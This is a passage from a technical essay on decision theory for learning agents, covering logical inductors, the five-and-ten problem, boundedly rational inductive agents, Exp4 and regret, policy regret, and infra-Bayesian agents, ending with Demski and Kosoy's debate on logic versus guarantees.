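where σ runs over strings of n bits, each describing one way things might be, and P̂_n[a](σ) is the probability that the market for action a gives to σ. The agent never divides by the price of its own action, so an unlikely action causes no instability. The prices for the actions it takes are those of a logical inductor whose traders can also see the agent's actions, so they keep all the usual guarantees.

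The scheme has no such guarantee for the other actions. While the agent takes the five, a trader who is wrong only about the ten scores as well as one who is right about both bills, so a rich trader can still keep the agent from taking the ten. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals and offers it as a natural baseline for other proposals.

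## The view that choices should be tested instead of beliefs

Benson-Tilsen's scheme still needs a figure for every action, including those the agent never takes. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) avoid this requirement in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. Their agent compares strategies, each with an action and a stated reward. It may keep rejecting a strategy whose stated reward is higher than the agent expects to earn only if it keeps testing the strategy and keeps getting less than the stated reward.

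### Promises, tests and records

On each day t the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It takes one and receives a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The options can change from day to day and can depend on what the agent did before. The theory's definitions don't use the rewards that the other options would have given. In the five-and-ten game you can read those rewards off the code, but elsewhere they may have no clear meaning. The agent tries to maximise only the current day's reward.

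Along with its choice, the agent gives an estimate e_t of the reward it will get. The first requirement is that it does not overestimate in the long run. The average

[(e_1 − r_1) + (e_2 − r_2) + … + (e_T − r_T)] / T

must eventually stay below any positive number you care to name. By itself this asks very little, since an agent could meet it by always taking the worst option and estimating correctly how bad it is.

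The second requirement concerns a set of hypotheses, which play the part that traders play for a logical inductor. A hypothesis gives a recommendation (one of the day's options) and a promise (a number between 0 and 1) every day. The set could contain every program under eight megabytes, or every neural network of a certain size, but usually it contains everything a computer can work out within some time limit. Four definitions link the agent to a hypothesis:

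- The agent rejects the hypothesis on a day when the promise is higher than the agent's own estimate.
- A test set is a set of days on which the agent took the recommended option.
- The record is the sum, over the test days so far, of the reward minus the promise. Five tests that each pay 0.5 after a promise of 0.8 give a record of −1.5.
- The agent covers the hypothesis if it rejects it on only finitely many days, or if there is a test set on which the record, read on the days of rejection, falls without limit.

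A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, is one that does not overestimate and covers every hypothesis in the set. It doesn't need to test a hypothesis that promises no more than the agent already expects. For example, the hypothesis "Take the five, promise 0.5" is accurate, but an agent that expects 1 can ignore it.

### Why a BRIA cannot settle for the five

In the five-and-ten game, with rewards of 0.5 and 1, consider the hypothesis "take the ten, promise 1".

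1. Suppose the agent takes the five on nearly every day. Its average reward is then about 0.5, and since it doesn't overestimate, its estimates can't average more than that in the long run.
2. Its estimate is therefore below 1 on infinitely many days, and on each of them it rejects the hypothesis.
3. To cover the hypothesis, it would need a test set on which the record falls without limit. But a test means taking the ten, which pays exactly what the hypothesis promised, so every test adds zero. If there are no tests, the record is also zero.
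4. The agent does not cover the hypothesis, so it is not a BRIA.

A BRIA can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so its estimate is eventually always 1. Its average reward must then tend to 1, and the share of days on which it takes the five must tend to zero.

A logical inductor could undervalue the ten forever because the agent never took it and the bets on it lapsed. If choices are tested instead of beliefs, an agent that has never tried the ten has no grounds for rejecting a hypothesis that recommends it.

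The argument also covers the machine on which Eisenstat's remedy failed because nobody could prove in time that it pays 1. Anyone can write down the hypothesis "Use the machine, promise 1" without a proof, and the agent receives the promised 1 whenever it tests that hypothesis.

### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues construct a BRIA by making the hypotheses bid for control of the agent, using virtual money.

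1. Each hypothesis bids its promise, or all its money if it has less than that.
2. The highest bidder wins. The agent takes the option it recommends, and uses the winning bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

The table follows three hypotheses through the five-and-ten game. To keep the numbers simple, each starts with some money, and the allowance is left out.

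| Day | "Five, promise 1" has | "Five, promise 0.5" has | "Ten, promise 1" has | Winner and its bid | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $0.60 | "Five, promise 1", $1.00 | 0.5 |
| 2 | $1.50 | $0.50 | $0.60 | "Five, promise 1", $1.00 | 0.5 |
| 3 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $0.60 | "Five, promise 1", $1.00 | 0.5 |
| 4 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0.60 | "Ten, promise 1", $0.60 | 1 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | "Ten, promise 1", $1.00 | 1 |

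The false promise loses 50 cents a day until it can no longer outbid the others. After one win, the true promise has enough money to bid its full dollar and then breaks even every day.

Starting rich helps a bad hypothesis only temporarily. If "five, promise 1" began with $10,000 and won every tie, it could keep the agent on the five for about 20,000 days before its money ran out. The rich trader in Garrabrant's example kept the agent on the five forever at no cost, because it could hold down the price of the ten. In the auction, nobody can bet against a hypothesis. Others can only stop it from winning by outbidding it, and whoever does so has to deliver the reward it promised or pay the difference.

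The allowance gives every hypothesis a chance. For example, the ith hypothesis on the list can receive 1/(n × i²) dollars on day n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without limit, though slowly. The third on the list would take about 4,550 days to accumulate a full dollar from its allowance alone.

The proof that the auction produces a BRIA mostly consists of tracking each hypothesis's money, which is its total allowance plus its net gains or losses on the days it won. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate on some day, it didn't have enough money to bid its promise, so it had less than a dollar. If this happens on infinitely many days while its allowance grows without limit, its net losses on the days it won must also grow without limit, so the agent covers it.

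As for the other requirement, no hypothesis can bid more than it has, so none can go into debt. The winners' combined loss therefore can't exceed the allowance they received. That loss is exactly the amount by which the agent's estimates exceed its rewards. With the formula above, all the hypotheses together receive about $24 in the first million days, so over that time the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most about 0.000024 a day on average.

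A hypothesis that promises slightly less than it delivers makes a small profit each time it wins. In an interview with Filan (2023), Caspar Oesterheld says that competition removes this profit if enough other hypotheses can predict the payoffs, as in an ordinary market.

### Betting on digits of π

Suppose an agent can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory of choice, the only advice is to compute the digit. Nobody is likely to be able to do that, and taking the 0.6 seems sensible because the digit is worth about 0.5 to anyone who can't predict it.

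Oesterheld and colleagues turn this into a sequence of choices. On day t the agent chooses between a known amount x_t and the value of the 2^t-th binary digit of π. They assume that these digits are evenly split between 0 and 1 and that the agent can't predict them better than chance. The agent should therefore take the digit when x_t is below 1/2 and the known amount when it is above. If x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.8, this strategy earns 0.65 a day on average, compared with 0.55 for always taking the known amount and 0.5 for always taking the digit.

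A BRIA learns to do this because of two sorts of hypothesis. The first, "Take the known amount, promise x_t", always delivers the reward it promises, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must be at least x_t from some day on. The agent could meet this condition by taking the known amount every day.

The other sort is "take the digit, promise slightly less than 1/2". If the promise is 0.49, each test adds 0.01 to the record on average, so the record rises without limit and the agent can again reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The promise must be below 1/2 because at exactly 1/2 the record would drift randomly above and below zero. Since the same holds for 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, in the limit the agent's estimates must be at least the larger of 1/2 and x_t.

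The agent's rewards must keep up with its estimates. If it can't guess the digits, it can earn that much only by taking the better option on all but a vanishing share of days.

### An option that pays only if you refuse it

Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a choice that would be a problem for an agent that knew everything. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, option a₀ pays 0.5 for certain. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program takes a₀ when run on this same choice, and 0 otherwise. The name refers to the seller in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, who puts money in the boxes she expects the buyer not to take.

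Suppose the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including what its own program will do, and always takes the better option. If it is going to take a₀, then a₁ is worth 1, so it takes a₁. If it is going to take a₁, then a₁ is worth 0, so it takes a₀. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent exists.

A BRIA has no difficulty here because only the rewards it receives matter. It gets 0 whenever it takes a₁, and it never receives the 1 that a₁ would have given on other days. "Take a₀, promise 0.5" always keeps its promise, so the agent's average reward must reach 0.5, which requires taking a₀ on all but a vanishing share of days.

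A hypothesis might still assign a₁ a value of 1 because the agent nearly always takes a₀. If it wins the auction, the agent takes a₁ and the hypothesis loses its whole bid. If a₀ always has a bid of 50 cents behind it, the hypothesis can win again only after its allowance builds up to more than 50 cents. Even if it is first on the list, its total allowance is about $7.50 after 1,000 days and $14.40 after a million, so the agent makes this mistake at most 14 times in the first 1,000 days and 28 times in the first million.

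### Why hypotheses must promise something

A simpler method is for an agent to test several strategies and use whichever has brought the highest rewards. Psychologists call this kind of rule the law of effect. Oesterheld and colleagues show that it can go badly wrong if the agent tests its strategies on different days.

Suppose the agent picks a number each day and receives that number as its reward. On poor days it can choose 0.2 or 0.4, and on rich days 0.6 or 0.9. The first strategy always takes the largest number. The second takes the smallest number above one half, or the largest if none is above it. If the agent happens to test the first strategy on poor days and the second on rich days, it receives 0.4 from the first and 0.6 from the second. The law of effect then favours the second strategy, though it does only as well as the first on poor days and worse on rich days.

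Promises remove this bias because they specify how much reward to expect on a given day. The strategy of taking the largest number promises 0.4 on poor days and 0.9 on rich ones, and it delivers both amounts. On a rich day, it promises more than the 0.6 that the other strategy can deliver, and the agent has no record that would justify rejecting it.

Testing both strategies on the same kinds of days would fix the simpler method only if the agent knew which features of a day matter. For example, testing the strategies on alternate days fails if rewards depend on whether the day is odd or even. According to Oesterheld and colleagues, any fixed schedule of tests is biased by some sequence of problems. Choosing tests at random, as in a clinical trial, avoids this only if the environment can't predict the agent's random numbers.

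A hypothesis can also specialise by promising 0 except on one rare kind of problem, and the auction will not select it the rest of the time.

### What a BRIA costs to run and what it earns

The first theorem shows that an agent with limited computing time can satisfy the definition. If every hypothesis takes at most some multiple of g(t) steps on day t, then there is a BRIA that takes at most some multiple of g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can be any function that is quick to compute and grows without limit, however slowly. For hypotheses that take t² steps, t² × log log t is enough. The extra factor can be this small because the auction needs to run only a finite number of hypotheses each day and can add new ones arbitrarily slowly.

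The construction for logical inductors is much slower. Oesterheld attributes this to the search for prices at which the traders' orders balance. The auction only requires finding the largest number in a list.

The extra factor q(t) can't disappear altogether, because a BRIA must be able to out-compute every hypothesis it judges. Suppose a BRIA were as quick to compute as its hypotheses. Then one hypothesis could run the agent's program to find the option the agent was about to take. On every day with at least two options and an estimate below 1, it would recommend a different option and promise 1. On other days it would promise 0. If there are infinitely many days of the first kind, the agent rejects this hypothesis infinitely often but never follows it when it promises 1. The hypothesis's record therefore can't fall, and the agent would fail to cover it.

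Another theorem generalises the five-and-ten argument. Suppose that each day some option gives a reward of at least L_t whenever the agent takes it, and that an efficient program can find the option and calculate L_t. Then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least the average of L_t. The guarantee on the option's reward has to be true, but nobody has to prove it.

Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes to extract money. A BRIA that can refuse a seller's offers and keep what it has will on average end up with at least that much. By the same theorem, it learns to take only the big box in Newcomb's problem.

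When payoffs are uncertain, the theorem is about average payoffs rather than guaranteed ones. A series of payoffs is pseudorandom with mean μ if no method that runs within a given time limit can pick out, in advance, days on which the average payoff differs from μ. The mean can vary from day to day, as long as it is easy to calculate. If an option's payoffs are pseudorandom with mean μ whenever the agent takes it, a BRIA that covers all efficient hypotheses earns at least μ a day on average in the long run. Similar results hold for truly random payoffs and for a different definition of pseudorandomness.

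The payoffs have to be unpredictable to the agent as well as to its hypotheses, because the agent decides when to run its tests. If it could foresee the digits of π, it might follow "take the digit, promise 0.49" only on days when the digit was 0, and the record would fall without limit even though half of all the digits are 1.

### Two BRIAs in the same game

The environment of one agent can contain another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each player might receive:

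| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 0.75 | 0 |
| You defect | 1 | 0.25 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A player who defects gets at least 0.25, and no other action guarantees as much. The theorem on guaranteed payoffs implies that a BRIA that plays this game every day will average at least 0.25 in the long run.

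Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their guaranteed amount, there is a pair of BRIAs whose play comes as close to it as you like, so little else about how BRIAs play is certain. Such results are called folk theorems. They are usually about players who cooperate in one round because they fear punishment in later rounds. A BRIA chooses based only on the current round's reward, so it must cooperate for a different reason.

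For the prisoner's dilemma, one construction has both agents always estimate 0.5. On 90 per cent of days, they both cooperate and get 0.75. On the remaining days, one player takes a particular action to test every hypothesis that recommends it and promises more than 0.5, while the other player defects. The player running the test gets 0 or 0.25, so each tested hypothesis loses at least 0.25 per test, and its record falls without limit. Neither agent overestimates, because the days of cooperation alone contribute 0.675 to the average reward, so both are BRIAs.

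The proof relies on the freedom to choose which days count as tests. "Cooperate, promise 0.7" would have kept its promise on 90 per cent of the days, but the agents leave those days out of its test set. Although that does no harm here, the same freedom lets two BRIAs settle on a pattern that gives each of them barely more than 0.25. The criterion permits both good and bad outcomes, much as the criterion for logical inductors permits both agents that take the ten and agents that take the five.

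It is less clear what ordinary BRIAs would do. If an agent plays an exact copy of itself, both auctions have the same winner every day. A hypothesis that recommends defecting earns 0.25 because both agents defect, while one that recommends cooperating earns 0.75, so the agents learn to cooperate. But Oesterheld told Filan that this may not last if the two agents can act independently. For instance, a hypothesis might recommend defecting only when a pixel on the wall has a particular value that the other agent doesn't see. It would then sometimes earn 1 by defecting against a cooperator.

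Some versions of the paper prove that under certain conditions BRIAs play a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only their own action. In the prisoner's dilemma this means both defect. In Oesterheld's own experiments the agents generally learned to defect, though he used fairly simple hypotheses that weren't designed to coordinate with the other side. At the time of the interview he was still working on the question. One idea was to let hypotheses include requests for tests at particular times, so that the hypotheses favouring cooperation would win the two auctions on the same days.

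### The price of testing

A new trader in a logical inductor can start with a tiny amount of money, so its bets hardly move the prices at first. If it is good, it will grow rich anyway, so there is little risk in trying it out. Oesterheld contrasts this with advice about what to do. You can ignore someone's predictions and still check whether they come true, but if you ignore advice to exercise more, you never find out whether it was right.

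A BRIA therefore has to act on a hypothesis to test it, and it has to keep testing any hypothesis that goes on promising more than the agent expects, because a hypothesis with a terrible record may just have been unlucky. In the five-and-ten game, this testing is no longer needed once the agent expects a reward of 1, because no hypothesis can promise more. In most problems, the best available reward is less than the maximum a hypothesis can promise, so the agent has to keep testing hypotheses that promise the maximum for a bad option.

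This is still exploration, even though no separate clause forces it. One efficient hypothesis recommends pressing a button that destroys everything the agent values, and promises a reward of 1. If the agent's estimate is below 1 on infinitely many days, the criterion requires it to press the button infinitely often, and it will do so once that hypothesis has enough money to win the auction. As in Garrabrant's result on forced exploration, the criterion doesn't account for the harm to later days.

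All the guarantees also hold only in the limit. Oesterheld says that how long a BRIA takes to do well depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets enough money to win and how much money goes to bad ones. Larger allowances get the right hypothesis there sooner but also give more money to bad ones. Suppose the tenth hypothesis on the list is the good one and needs 50 cents to outbid the rest.

| Allowance of hypothesis i on day n | The tenth hypothesis has 50 cents after | All hypotheses together receive, in the first million days |
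|---|---|---|
| 1/(n × i²) | about 3 × 10²¹ days | about $24 |
| 1/(√n × i²) | about 660 days | about $3,300 |

The proof requires only that each hypothesis receive unlimited money over time and that the average amount handed out per day go to zero. Both formulas meet these conditions. With the more generous formula, the agent finds the good hypothesis far sooner, but bad hypotheses have over a hundred times as much to spend on winning. The right balance depends on how far down the list the good hypothesis is, which nobody knows beforehand.

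### Plans and beliefs

A BRIA will take a box that gives a high reward today even if taking it lowers the rewards of the next 1,000 days. If the agent's choices fall into episodes that don't affect one another, it can avoid this problem by treating a plan for a whole episode as a single option. For an agent whose choices never stop having consequences, Oesterheld suggests that hypotheses could promise the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, and that the auction could pay the winner gradually as the rewards arrive.

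He hasn't analysed this in detail, and he expects complications. A hypothesis with an excellent 100-day plan may lose the auction on day 50 to another hypothesis that promises a great deal and does something foolish. The first hypothesis has to allow for this in its bid, which makes a good long plan less likely to ever win.

A BRIA also has nothing like the beliefs of a logical inductor. It estimates only the reward from the option it takes, and the criterion does not require its estimates on different problems to be consistent with each other. One can make it state probabilities by giving it a choice of prices for a bet on a coin toss, with rewards that favour the honest price of 50 cents. It will learn to answer 50 cents nearly every day. But because it keeps testing hypotheses that recommend other prices, it also gives each of the other answers infinitely often, so its answers never settle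 as an inductor's prices do. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could also make the agent's estimates coherent.

They conjecture that logical inductors could be used to build BRIAs if the agent randomises its actions. A trader can imitate any efficient hypothesis by buying the conditional contract on the recommended action whenever its price is well below the reward the hypothesis promises. If the agent occasionally tries every action, these contracts don't always lapse. If the promised rewards were delivered, the trader could make unlimited money, so the price would have to rise to meet the promise.

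This is only an outline, and Oesterheld and colleagues offer no proof. Forced exploration at a fixed rate is not enough, because with a threshold of one in a hundred, Garrabrant's agent averages 0.995 on the two bills, whereas a BRIA has to average 1. The trials would have to become rarer over time, as they do under density-zero exploration.

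## The view that regret is the right standard

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the reward of the one it takes. The usual standard for such an agent is regret, which is how much less reward it receives than the best fixed strategy in a given set would have. The BRIA criterion judges an agent only by the rewards it receives, whereas regret also counts the rewards it passed up.

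Let D_t(a) be the reward that option a offers on day t. If the agent takes a_t and a strategy h recommends h_t, the agent's regret against h after T days is

[D_1(h_1) − D_1(a_1)] + [D_2(h_2) − D_2(a_2)] + … + [D_T(h_T) − D_T(a_T)].

The agent's average regret vanishes if this sum, divided by T, tends to zero or less for every strategy in the set. An agent that always takes the five has a regret of 0.5 a day against "take the ten", so its average regret does not vanish.

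### How Exp4 learns from the rewards it sees

The agent can't calculate its regret, because it never sees the rewards the other options would have given. Exp4, an algorithm by Peter Auer and colleagues, estimates those rewards. It keeps a weight for each strategy and does the following every day.

1. It gives each option a probability in proportion to the total weight of the strategies that recommend it, except for a small share γ of the probability, which it divides equally among the K options.
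2. It draws an option at random and receives the reward.
3. It divides that reward by the probability of the option it drew, and uses the result as its estimate for that option. Its estimate for every other option is zero.
4. It multiplies each strategy's weight by e^(γx/K), where x is the estimate for the option the strategy recommended.

The estimates are wrong on any single day but right on average, because rarer trials get more weight. If the agent takes the ten with probability 0.05, its estimate for the ten is 20 on one day in twenty and zero on the rest, for an average of 1.

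This solves the five-and-ten problem. With γ at 0.1, the logarithm of the weight on "take the five" rises by 0.025 a day on average, and the logarithm of the weight on "take the ten" rises by 0.05. Suppose "take the five" starts with 10,000 times the weight of "take the ten". The logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the lead lasts about 370 days. After that the agent comes to take the ten on 95 per cent of days, and taking the five on the other days loses it an average of 0.025 a day. Lowering γ over time shrinks that loss towards zero. Garrabrant's rich trader kept its fortune because the agent never tried the ten, whereas Exp4 keeps trying both actions whatever their starting weights.

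Exp4 also has a guarantee for a finite number of days. If γ is chosen to suit the length of the game, the expected regret against N strategies over T days with K options is at most about 2.63 × √(T × K × ln N). With two options and a million strategies, this bound averages 0.14 a day over 10,000 days and 0.014 a day over a million. The criteria for logical inductors and BRIAs give no guarantee by any particular day. But Exp4 has to run all million strategies every day.

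### When the environment predicts the choice

The guarantee holds only if the environment can't foresee the random draw. Otherwise, no agent can keep its regret low in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which has a safe option worth 0.5 and a risky one that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the safe one and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent takes the risky option on a share q of days, so it earns 0.5(1 − q) a day on average. "Always safe" would earn 0.5. The regret formula counts "always risky" as earning 1 on each day the agent played safe, or 1 − q on average. The agent's regret is therefore 0.5q against the first strategy and 0.5(1 − q) against the second, and at least one of these is always 0.25 or more.

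A BRIA takes the safe option nearly every day, so its average regret is 0.5, the worst possible in this game. It also earns 0.5, which is the most a deterministic agent can get.

Now suppose the agent can toss a coin the environment can't see, and the risky option gives a reward of 1 if a separate run of the program, with its own coin tosses, plays safe. If the agent takes the risky option with probability p, that option is worth 1 − p. At p = 0.5 both options are worth 0.5 and regret is zero. But the agent's expected reward is (1 − p)(0.5 + p), which reaches its maximum of 0.5625 at p = 0.25. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that when an action gives a high reward only if the agent takes it rarely, regret minimisers take it too often.

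They accept that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice. To predict one, an adversary would need its source code, the state of its random number generator and the exact content of inputs such as video streams. They still find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on the ability to randomise, since one can imagine an agent with no private source of randomness.

### Where less regret means less reward

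Their stronger objection grants the agent its coin. They describe a version of Newcomb's problem with two options, in which p is the probability that the agent takes the first. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more than the first. The agent's expected reward is

p(1/4 + p/2) + (1 − p)(1/4 + 3p/4) = 1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

The best single option on the day is the second, worth 1/4 + 3p/4. Subtracting the agent's reward leaves a regret of p²/4.

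| p | First option pays | Second option pays | Agent's expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. An agent whose average regret vanishes must keep p close to zero on all but a vanishing share of days, so its average reward falls to 0.25 even though 0.75 is available. This happens to Exp4 because the second option looks better as long as p is well above zero. Exp4 therefore gives that option more weight, which lowers p and the reward from both options. A deterministic BRIA gets 0.75 because it receives the promised reward whenever it follows the hypothesis "take the first option, promise 0.75".

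If the second option gives the same reward as the first, an agent has zero regret whatever it does, although its reward can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Oesterheld and colleagues add that regret learning necessarily converges to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Two copies of such a learner get 0.25 each instead of the 0.75 they would get if both cooperated, because each compares its reward with what it would have received by defecting while the other's action stayed the same.

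A causal decision theorist could accept this result, since the second option pays more whatever the prediction was. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the rational choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial. But regret was supposed to measure how much reward an agent misses, and here the agent with the lowest regret misses the most.

### Comparing with a strategy followed throughout

A defender of regret can reply that the formula makes the wrong comparison. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) made this point in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* about environments that react to the agent's past actions. The formula scores the rival strategy using rewards that depended on what the agent actually did, not on what the rival would have done. An agent can therefore keep its regret low by repeating an action that makes every option worthless the next day. They describe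 such an agent as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad".

They propose policy regret, which compares the agent's total reward with what the best strategy would have earned if followed from the first day. This ranks the strategies correctly in the Newcomb-like game. Always taking the first option would have earned 0.75 a day, so an agent that does so has no policy regret, while one that always takes the second option has a policy regret of 0.5 a day. The first agent still has ordinary regret, even though policy regret might seem the stricter standard. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the general question of whether an agent without policy regret must also have no ordinary regret, and this game shows that it need not.

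Arora and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee vanishing policy regret against every environment. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment penalizes the one it is more likely to try first. If the agent starts with that action, every option yields a reward of 0 from then on, and otherwise every option yields 1. The agent has at least an even chance of starting with the penalized action, so its expected policy regret is about 0.5 a day or more. Its ordinary regret is zero, because all options yield the same reward on any given day. Ordinary regret likewise doesn't count the loss from pressing the button that destroys everything the agent values.

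If each day's reward depends only on the agent's current action and its actions over a fixed number of past days, the agent can do better by repeating each action for a long batch of days and treating the batch as a single trial. Suppose the predictor in the Newcomb-like game sets p to the share of the last ten days on which the agent took the first option. In a batch of 100 days, only the first ten days' rewards depend on what the agent did before the batch. On the other 90, the reward is 0.75 a day if the batch uses the first option and 0.25 if it uses the second, so the agent learns to take the first. Learning is slower with this method. Over a million days, ignoring constants, Arora and colleagues' bound for bandits is about 0.01 a day, whereas the bound on ordinary regret is about 0.001.

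The reply relies on policy regret, which is defined only if there is a fact about how the environment would have treated a different agent. The BRIA criterion was designed not to require such facts.

### Guarantees for environments the agent can't fully model

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads the research group CORAL, bases her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, on regret. In a 2019 discussion with Demski, she said that she looks at which requirements an algorithm satisfies, while he looks at what happens inside it. She argued that nobody yet knows how intelligent agents work, but that we should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is. Her usual requirement is a bound on the agent's regret against the optimal policy in every environment of some class. The bound refers only to reward, but the algorithms she uses to prove such bounds do make predictions, because they act on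 a sampled model, as Thompson sampling does.

No agent can meet this standard if the class contains traps that look safe. Kosoy either restricts the class, for example to environments that restart in each episode, or compares the agent with an optimal agent that knows what the user knows, instead of one that knows the true environment. Under the second approach, an agent that falls into a trap nobody could have foreseen has no regret.

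Another difficulty is that the usual proofs assume the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. As Kosoy explained to Filan in 2021, an agent has to work with all its hypotheses, so each of them must take less computation than the agent does. The hypotheses therefore can't include the agent itself or any world that contains it.

Her answer is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis may describe the world only in part. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, let a model M assign to each action a whole set of probability distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick any distribution from the set, and may change its pick every day in response to what the agent has done. The value of an action is its expected reward in the worst case that the model allows:

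f_M(a) = the minimum, over the distributions μ in M(a), of the expected reward of a under μ.

The agent's regret against M over T days is then T times the highest such value, minus the reward the agent expects to collect. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a mystery box whose contents she chooses each day, and the alternative gives a reward of 0.5. The agent can't model the shopkeeper, but one of its hypotheses is that the box is always worth at least 0.6 on average. If this is true, an agent with low regret must earn nearly 0.6 a day or more. If the class also contains the hypothesis "at least 0.8" and that is true too, the agent must earn nearly 0.8 a day or more.

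This is close to the BRIA guarantee for cases where the agent does receive the reward that a hypothesis promises. It also covers the two bills, because "the ten pays 1" is a true model, so the agent must average nearly 1. Unlike the BRIA criterion, it gives rates. For problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, Appel and Kosoy bound the total regret over T episodes by roughly H√(S³AT), where the best earlier bound was H²∛(SAT²). With five states, two actions and a million episodes of ten steps, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on regret per episode is about 0.16 instead of 2.2. Their algorithm estimates the model by imitating a prediction market. It is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm could do as well.

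The strength of the guarantee depends on the models and on what counts as an action. In the Newcomb-like game, a model that says only that the first option yields between 0.25 and 0.75, and the second between 0.25 and 1, is true. But its worst case is 0.25 for both options, so the guarantee requires no more than the regret minimiser already gets. Appel and Kosoy's framework can also treat a whole policy as a single action. If the agent settles on a policy before the predictor reads it, always taking the first option yields exactly 0.75, and the guarantee requires the agent to learn to get that much.

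### Keeping a plan after learning something

Judging plans by their worst case can make an agent abandon a good plan halfway through. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. You win a dollar if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, someone tells you so, and you then win a dollar if you correctly guess whether it is red or black.

Beforehand, the plan "say black" wins on 60 balls out of 90, whatever the mixture, while "say red" might win on only 30, so you plan to say black. Then you hear that the ball isn't yellow. If you now update each possible mixture on this, black is worth 0 in the worst case, because there may be no black balls, while red is worth at least 1/3. You switch to red, although your original plan had a better guarantee.

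The infra-Bayesian rule avoids the switch by counting the reward from the branch that didn't happen. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) builds each hypothesis out of pairs (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. The agent values a plan by its worst pair, and there is one pair for each possible mixture of balls in the urn. When the agent learns that an event has not happened, it removes the event from every μ and adds the expected reward from that event to the matching b. With n black balls, the yellow branch contributes (60 − n)/90. Saying black is then worth n/90 + (60 − n)/90 = 2/3 for every n. Saying red is worth 30/90 + (60 − n)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so you stay with black. If each hypothesis contains only one pair, the rule reduces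 to Bayes' theorem.

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working agent of this kind, for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. In an environment with uncertainty that probabilities can't describe, the agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary reinforcement learners. It also chose the best option in Newcomb's problem. These are small demonstrations, and the agent has a world model that specifies what type of environment it is in.

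### Are guarantees enough?

Demski agrees that the infra-Bayesian guarantee is worth having. AIXI is guaranteed only to take the action that looks best by its own beliefs, which ensures hardly anything about reward, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent will eventually do at least as well as any true partial hypothesis implies it can. But Demski disputes whether we can learn enough about good reasoning from such a guarantee.

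In the 2019 discussion, he compared logic with prediction. An agent wants reward, but it learns a great deal by trying to predict what it will see, even before it acts. He argued that it can also learn by working through situations it hasn't met. Once you understand the rules of chess, you can improve by thinking about possible games, without losing thousands of real ones. He wanted a theory of rational agents to account for this.

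Kosoy replied that she could give natural models of how prediction helps an agent act well, but not of how logic does. She asked for a precise statement of what logical reasoning is supposed to achieve, rather than algorithms that use logic because people seem to use it. She would give the agent a computer to run programs on and let it learn what computations are good for. To study agents that can read each other's source code, she would take a population of learners, repeatedly pair them up for single games, and let them learn from experience how to reason about code. In Demski's tradition, such agents instead prove theorems about each other.

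Demski and Kosoy returned to the matter in 2021, in the comments on Demski's post about counterfactuals. Demski said that infra-Bayesianism does not "respect logic", meaning that it does not assign probability one to every statement with a short enough proof. Kosoy asked for a concrete problem where this would make her agent fail. Demski answered that he had none and did not think he could produce one. He found it plausible that her agent would cope with Troll Bridge by discarding any hypothesis that did badly there. But this would not show what the correct reasoning is, which he considers an important question for anyone who wants to understand counterfactuals.

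Kosoy also questioned the starting point of logical induction, asking why an agent should care whether traders could exploit its beliefs if its environment offers no such trades. In her view, beliefs matter because they serve action, so the requirements on beliefs should follow from those on action. Demski accepted this as a weakness and said he would welcome a formal link between the two. In his defence, arguments about exploitation keep yielding properties that people want for other reasons.

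Demski supported logical induction with the example of an agent that wants only that somebody presses a certain button at some time, however late. Since no finite wait shows that this goal has failed, it is hard to say what computable beliefs about it should be. Demski thinks a logical inductor's expectations give a sensible answer. Kosoy doubts that goals about unlimited time are reasonable. She said a theory that kept all the strengths of infra-Bayesianism and allowed more kinds of goal would convince her, but she did not think logical induction was such a theory. Demski agreed, and suspects that a broader theory contains both, perhaps a market with separate prices for buying and selling.

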